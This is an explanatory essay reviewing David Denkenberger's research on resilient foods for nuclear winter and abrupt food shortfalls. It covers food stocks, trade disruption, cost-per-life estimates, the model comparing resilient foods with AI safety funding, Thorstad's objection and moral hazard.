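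All these estimates depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, which scientists disagree about. Jehn writes that estimates of how readily modern cities would burn range so widely that nuclear winter is impossible at one end and guaranteed at the other. The US Congress ordered a review from the National Academies, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The review committee concluded that uncertainty accumulates at each step from the weapons to the food supply, and it found major gaps in what is known about how abrupt cooling affects crops. Jehn adds that nobody has calibrated crop models for the dim light of a nuclear winter. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University and ALLFED were still running growth-chamber trials in February 2026.

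The estimate of four to seven months of food stocks may be too low. Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues, in *The Largest Crop Production Shocks*, cite a figure of just under a year for the world, but only about six months for Africa and parts of Asia. If countries shared their food, nearly 12 months of stocks would come close to the 13 months that the 2015 scenario requires.

How long food stocks would last depends on the season and on what counts as food. Richards (2025) calculates in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* that American stocks would last 21 to 22 months if agriculture were lost in September, just before the maize and soy harvest, and almost 70 months if it were lost in December. These figures assume that Americans waste less, live on 2,100 kilocalories a day and eat all the edible crops they now use for feed and fuel.

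Baum and colleagues feared that transport would stop. Trade could collapse even if transport continued, because the main exporters have some of the most vulnerable harvests. In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) modelled this by cutting each country's existing exports of wheat, maize, soya beans and rice in proportion to its crop losses. In their model, most countries lost between 50% and 100% of their imports after the larger war between India and Pakistan, and most lost almost all of them after a full nuclear winter. The model leaves out export bans, which would make the losses worse, and new trade routes, which would reduce them.

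In *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024) estimated how much continued trade would help in a severe nuclear winter. They calculated how many people could receive 2,100 kilocalories a day if everyone else received nothing, as in the 2015 paper's lifeboat allocation. Without food trade or adaptation, the world could feed 15% of its people. The table shows the results if countries ration their stocks, cut waste and feed people before livestock and biofuel plants.

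| Food trade | Without resilient foods | With resilient foods |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 51% | 68% |
| Continues | 69% | 109% |

Resilient foods, the broader category that also includes seaweed, greenhouses and relocated crops, add 17 percentage points without trade and 40 with it. The combined effect of trade and resilient foods is therefore greater than the sum of their separate effects, because trade moves the new food to places that cannot make it. Denkenberger's claim that everyone could eat holds only in the scenario with both trade and resilient foods, and that scenario still includes some farming.

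Rivers and colleagues describe their analysis as a best case. It leaves out damaged infrastructure, continued fighting and economic collapse, and it assumes that governments have prepared. Stockpiles still matter because, if trade stopped, a country like Nigeria would run short of food within six months, before most resilient foods could arrive.

The list of promising resilient foods has changed since 2015. Richards estimates that growing mushrooms takes 15 to 25 times as much wood per calorie as turning the wood into sugar, so mushrooms look like a poor choice for feeding large populations. Bacteria that live on natural gas look better. Feeding the whole United States with them would take about 16% of the country's annual gas production, 6% of its electricity and $530 billion worth of factories. Richards thinks the country could probably build the factories before its food ran out, with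 little room for error if the disaster struck in September. The bacteria do not provide complete nutrition, so people would also need other foods or supplements.

García Martínez and colleagues cite an estimate that simple plastic greenhouses could supply about 30% of the world's food after the first year. That is close to the 35% assigned to all alternative foods in the second year of the 2015 scenario. But nobody has tested whether countries could build greenhouses that fast, and factories may not be able to make enough plastic sheet.

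Denkenberger co-wrote the review, the trade study and the famine model, and Jehn also works for ALLFED, so much of the evidence for resilient foods comes from the organisation that promotes them. Jehn writes that nothing in physics or current technology rules out producing enough food in a nuclear winter, but acknowledges the main gap, which is that there are no clear ideas for keeping countries trading and cooperating after a nuclear war.

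## Does GCRI's approach show in how Denkenberger weighs resilience against other ways to reduce risk?

Denkenberger's later papers estimate how much a sum of money would reduce the long-term harm from each of a few catastrophic risks, and where the next dollar would do the most good. This looks a lot like the integrated assessment GCRI proposed for all such risks, but much of the method came from outside GCRI.

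### What Denkenberger took from GCRI

GCRI appointed Denkenberger to work on integrated assessment. Three years later, Taylor, Denkenberger and Pearce wrote *Integrative Risk Management for abrupt catastrophes destroying 10%-20% of global food supply* for a 2016 conference of the Global Risk Forum in Davos, and Denkenberger's affiliation on the paper still included the web address of GCRI's integrated assessment page. They urge relief agencies, governments and industry to prepare for losses of 10% to 20% of the world's food, because most researchers had studied either much smaller shocks or near-total collapse. They don't compare risks in the paper, but they list as an open question how valuable this research is compared with climate adaptation or raising incomes in the poorest countries. Integrated assessment is meant to answer that kind of question.

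GCRI's influence shows most clearly in the estimate Denkenberger uses for the probability of nuclear war. In *We could feed all eight billion people through a nuclear winter*, a podcast interview that Wiblin and Harris (2018) produced for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he credited the estimate to Baum and Barrett, "two of my colleagues" at GCRI. They had studied past false alarms and built a fault tree of the steps by which one side might attack because it wrongly believed it was under attack. Denkenberger used their estimate in 2018 and a revised version in 2022.

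He credited the rest of his method to other sources. He learned to use very wide ranges for uncertain quantities from the rationality community, a largely online network of people interested in reasoning well. Readers' comments and the work of 80,000 Hours persuaded him to count more of the ways a catastrophe could damage the distant future. For the risk from AI, he adapted the Oxford Prioritisation Project's model, which drew on work by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey.

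His engineering job probably influenced him too. His team at Ecova looked for wasted energy that others had overlooked. Its work on computer power supplies, mostly done before he joined, cost less than $1 million and saved about $1 billion worth of energy. The change would probably have happened anyway, so that figure counts only the savings from making it happen a few years sooner. Denkenberger concluded that work on neglected problems can bring unusually large returns, and he makes the same argument for resilient foods.

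Denkenberger also influenced GCRI. Baum and Barrett's paper on integrated assessment cites his book. In an online Q&A, Baum called growing food from fossil fuels and trees an especially promising idea and credited it to Denkenberger and Pearce. The 2015 food paper doesn't show who influenced whom, because it has five authors and doesn't specify who contributed which idea.

### The price of a life

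In 2016 and 2017, Denkenberger and Pearce published two studies of what it would cost to save lives by preparing alternative foods, the first for the whole world and the second for the United States. Both use the Monte Carlo method. Denkenberger and Pearce gave each uncertain quantity a range of values, and a computer picked one value from each range and calculated the cost per life saved. Repeating this thousands of times shows how widely the cost could vary.

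The global study is about a sudden loss of roughly 10% of the world's food, for instance from a large volcanic eruption, a regional nuclear war or extreme weather on several continents. Denkenberger and Pearce estimated the probability at about 1% a year, with a range of 0.3% to 3%. They expected about 500 million deaths, with a range of 20 million to 2 billion. They estimated that alternative foods would have a 0.1% to 1% chance of preventing the famine without further preparation, 1% to 10% with an international plan, and 3% to 30% with a plan and experiments.

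They concluded that planning, research and development would save lives for between 20 cents and $400 each. Malaria nets, a standard comparison in charity research, cost thousands of dollars per life saved. The estimate is so low because, in rough terms, a 1% annual chance of 500 million deaths means 5 million expected deaths a year, or 100 million over 20 years. If $100 million of preparation raised the chance of feeding everyone by ten percentage points, it would save 10 million expected lives at $10 each. If it raised the chance by only a tenth of a point, each life would still cost just $1,000.

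The result therefore depends heavily on the death toll. A world that lost 10% of its food could still feed everyone by wasting less and giving less grain to animals. People would die because they could not afford the higher prices, so aid or rationing could save many of them without any new foods. Denkenberger told Wiblin and Harris that the head of the International Food Policy Research Institute was fairly optimistic about coping with a 10% shortfall, but not a 20% or 30% shortfall.

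For the American study, *Cost-effectiveness of interventions for alternate food in the United States*, Denkenberger and Pearce (2017) considered nuclear winter, the only catastrophe they thought could cause starvation there. They calculated that saving a life would cost at most $20,000. That is far less than the millions of dollars Americans typically pay to save a life through regulation or health care, but a donor willing to help people anywhere could save several lives by spending $20,000 on malaria nets.

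### Resilient foods against AI safety

Neither study compares food with other ways of reducing catastrophic risk. Denkenberger made that comparison with AI safety, research meant to stop advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, because people who study threats to humanity's survival tended to regard it as the top priority. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) published the fullest comparison, *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*. They measure harm as the share of humanity's long-term potential that a catastrophe would destroy. They assume the same potential for both risks, so they can compare the two without estimating how much the future is worth. GCRI's formula avoids that estimate in the same way.

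They ran two versions of the model. Denkenberger chose the inputs for one, taking some from a survey of researchers on global catastrophic risk. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, chose the inputs for the other. The table gives the average values.

| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Annual probability of full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
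| Long-term potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss that preparation would prevent | 30% | 20% |
| Annual probability of a 10% food shortfall | 3% | 0.9% |
| Long-term potential lost in such a shortfall | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of that loss that preparation would prevent | 30% | 30% |
| Cost of preparation | $80 million | $40 million |
| Years for which it stays useful | 20 | 75 |

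The two versions' estimates of the long-term harm from a 10% shortfall differ by a factor of more than 400. When average probability is multiplied by average harm, the expected loss to the long-term future from 10% shortfalls is larger than that from nuclear war in the survey version, but very small in Sandberg's.

Both versions use the same inputs for AI, which imply that AI would destroy about 5% of humanity's potential on average. Doubling the work of an expected 500 safety researchers would prevent 3% of that loss. One more researcher would cost $6 million over a career and would draw others into the field. On these averages, the $6 million would save about a thousandth of one percent of humanity's potential.

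The next table shows how often resilient foods came out as more cost-effective than AI safety.

| Money spent on resilient foods | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar, in 2022 | 98% | 99% |
| The first $100 million, on average | 92% | 97% |
| The hundred-millionth dollar | 84% | 93% |

The preprint's abstract gives slightly higher figures in places, but the published abstract matches the survey version here. Sandberg's version gives greater confidence even though it assumes much less harm, mainly because its ranges are narrower. These percentages account for variation in the model's inputs within the chosen ranges, but not for the chance that the ranges or the model are wrong. Denkenberger and colleagues say that chance significantly reduces their confidence.

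Much of the advantage comes from how little anyone had spent on resilient foods. The authors assume that the value of another dollar falls in proportion to the money already spent. They put past spending on resilient foods at under $1 million and assess AI safety as if it had already received $3 billion. Under that assumption, almost any useful but neglected measure would look good at first.

In an earlier paper, *Long-term Cost-effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) made the same kind of comparison for disasters that leave crops standing but shut down the machinery people depend on. A solar storm, a high-altitude nuclear explosion, a cyberattack or a pandemic that kept people from work could do this. Preparation would include a backup radio network and plans for farming with hand tools and animals. They estimated a 50%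 to 88% probability that spending about $40 million on such preparation would be more cost-effective than spending on AI safety.

Neither paper recommends moving money from AI safety. In the version of the electricity paper they posted online, Denkenberger and colleagues wrote that AI safety was more important overall and should get more money in total. In *What does humanity need to survive after a global catastrophe?*, a 2021 episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, Denkenberger suggested spending a few hundred million dollars on resilient foods and billions on AI. This is consistent with the results, because resilient foods are a good use of the first money but soon require less funding. It also fits Barrett's advice to fund the most cost-effective measure first and then the next. ALLFED's summary of the 2022 paper is less balanced, because it calls resilient foods a top priority and leaves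 out the larger budget for AI.

### Inputs that have dated

The 2022 paper gives GPT-3 as its example of AI becoming more general. Forecasters' timelines for advanced AI have since shortened sharply. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, all the authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Denkenberger and colleagues recognised that advanced AI would cut short the value of resilient foods, either by destroying humanity or by supplying much better technology. If preparation stayed useful for two years instead of 20 and nothing else changed, the hundred-millionth dollar spent on resilient foods would fall from six times as cost-effective as AI safety to about 0.6 times in the survey version.

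But the AI inputs would have to change too. The model spreads most of the AI risk over a century and assumes that funding covers a researcher's whole career, much of which could now come too late. If AI arrives earlier, it might be more dangerous, but new researchers might also have less time to help, so it isn't clear which side a new calculation would favour.

Denkenberger's argument from urgency has weakened more clearly. In 2018 he said that if he had $3 billion for protecting the long-term future, he might at first spend more on food than on AI. People knew what food research to do, and a nuclear war could happen that year, while few thought an AI catastrophe could. Anyone who accepts the new forecast has much less reason to put food first.

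### Who supplied the numbers

The 2022 paper's four authors all worked on resilient foods. They point out that two of them had also published on AI safety, and they used the survey to bring in other opinions. But only eight of the 32 researchers they approached replied, and two of those eight were authors themselves. In 2018 Denkenberger had reported seven replies, which on average put the loss from full-scale nuclear war at 17% of humanity's potential. By 2022 the average was 42%. One extra reply could not have raised it that much, so either people had changed their answers or different people had answered. An average that can more than double in this way is weak support for a confidence of 84%.

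Denkenberger was sometimes more cautious than his respondents. They estimated that ALLFED's work up to 2018 had reduced the long-term harm from a nuclear war by 4%, while he estimated about 1%. He told Wiblin and Harris that he was fairly optimistic that civilization would recover from a collapse. But he was concerned that a catastrophe might do lasting damage in other ways, for example by leaving people with worse values that they then built into AI.

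Wiblin thought the 2018 model's probability of nuclear war was too high. It averaged nearly 2% a year, which would imply a 72% chance of war over 70 years. Denkenberger accepted that decades without a nuclear war were a reason to lower the estimate, though he noted that the model left out deliberate attacks and wars involving China. The 2022 paper adjusts for the years without nuclear war and uses the 0.6% in the table.

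Wiblin also asked why a few dozen people should prepare when hundreds of millions would be working on the problem after a disaster. Denkenberger answered that some research can't be rushed, since a crop trial takes months however many people help, and that governments might start fighting over food before they learned there could be enough for everyone. These are good reasons to do the experiments now, but they don't show how much the experiments would raise the chance of success, which the survey asked people to guess.

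Denkenberger and his coauthors tested whether pessimistic inputs would reverse the result. To reverse it, they had to set the three to five most important inputs for resilient foods near the bottom of their ranges at the same time. This would be more reassuring if the inputs were independent, but people enthusiastic about resilient foods could easily be too optimistic about several at once.

### Thorstad's objection

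In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues that estimates of the long-term value of reducing risk are often far too high. He says they count reductions in risk over all future time, even though people today can mostly affect only the next century or so. He adds that they ignore the other dangers humanity would still face and assume an enormous future population.

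The second mistake can matter a great deal. If other causes gave humanity a 20% chance of extinction every century, it could expect to last only about four more centuries, so saving it from one danger would be worth far less than millions of years of life. Thorstad applies this to a published estimate for biosecurity. In the most favourable of its three models, the 20% background risk raises the cost of saving a year of life from between 12.5 cents and $5 to between $50 and $200.

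The objection largely doesn't apply to Denkenberger's comparison of resilience with AI safety. That comparison counts only the years for which preparation would stay useful, and a shorter or emptier future reduces the value of resilience and AI safety alike. The objection also doesn't apply to the estimates of cost per life saved, because they don't depend on future generations. It does apply when someone uses the long-term argument to rank resilient foods above malaria nets, because the size of the future no longer cancels out.

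Thorstad's point about population could even strengthen the case for food resilience. If birth rates stay low, perhaps only 20 to 30 billion people are still to be born. Wars and famines in the coming decades could then reduce the number of future lives by a tenth or a hundredth as much as extinction would. Preventing a famine would therefore be more valuable, relative to preventing extinction, than it is in a future with trillions of people.

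### Would a backup make war more likely?

Moral hazard is a more direct objection to resilience, because a backup food supply could weaken the will to prevent nuclear war. Denkenberger doubts that leaders deciding whether to launch would think about food in other countries. He takes more seriously the possibility that governments would keep larger arsenals. Reagan and Gorbachev both cited nuclear winter as a reason to reduce their arsenals, so a government that believed people could survive a nuclear winter might have less reason to disarm.

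Denkenberger and colleagues use the end of the Cold War to estimate how much moral hazard would reduce the benefit of resilient foods. Research on nuclear winter had raised the expected death toll of a nuclear war roughly tenfold, from hundreds of millions to billions. Arsenals then shrank by about 20%, which they think reduced the potential damage by only about 10%, since the weapons removed would have hit less important targets. From this small response to a tenfold increase in perceived harm, they calculate that moral hazard would cancel about 1% of the benefit. The survey version uses 4% to allow for error. Sandberg's version uses 0.4%, partly because the Soviet Union was running out of money and might have disarmed anyway.

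One historical episode is weak evidence for such a precise figure, and the calculation covers the size of arsenals, not the likelihood of war. Denkenberger gave Wiblin a less favourable comparison from his work on energy. People who install efficient light bulbs may leave them on longer, and studies have found that the real saving can be only 80% of what was expected. If resilient foods lost 20% of their benefit in the same way, they would still be worth having. They would do more harm than good only if halving the damage from a nuclear war more than doubled its probability. Denkenberger considers that very unlikely, since leaders and their countries would still face the bombs themselves. According to a comment on *Should we be spending no less on alternate foods*, his earlier comparison with AI, deterrence would survive because each side could still kill half of the other's population, but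 a missile shield would be more dangerous because it could make striking first attractive.

### Prevention, resilience and AI since 2022

The 2022 paper says that preventing nuclear war would be the best outcome, but that governments and charities already spend billions of dollars a year on it. Denkenberger has also worked on prevention. He co-wrote a paper arguing that no country should want more than about 100 nuclear weapons, because using more would damage the climate enough to harm the attacker even if nobody retaliated. He doesn't think prevention matters less than food, but he favours spending the next dollar on food because so few people work on it.

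*It's time to consider Global Catastrophic Food Failures* (Wescombe, García Martínez and colleagues, 2025), which lists Denkenberger last of nine authors, calls for a new field of research on sudden, extreme food shortages. ALLFED's summary lists AI among the possible causes, along with war, volcanoes, climate change and pandemics. AI is thus one more reason to prepare, whereas the earlier papers treated AI safety mainly as a rival use of money. The abstract cites forecasts of a more than 10% chance this century for each of nuclear war, an eruption large enough to change the climate, and a collapse of the Atlantic current that warms Europe. The abstract doesn't rank food resilience against prevention or AI safety.

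The authors define a global catastrophic food failure as a shortage that overwhelms the ability of governments and companies to respond. The 2015 paper defined a global food supply catastrophe in much the same way.
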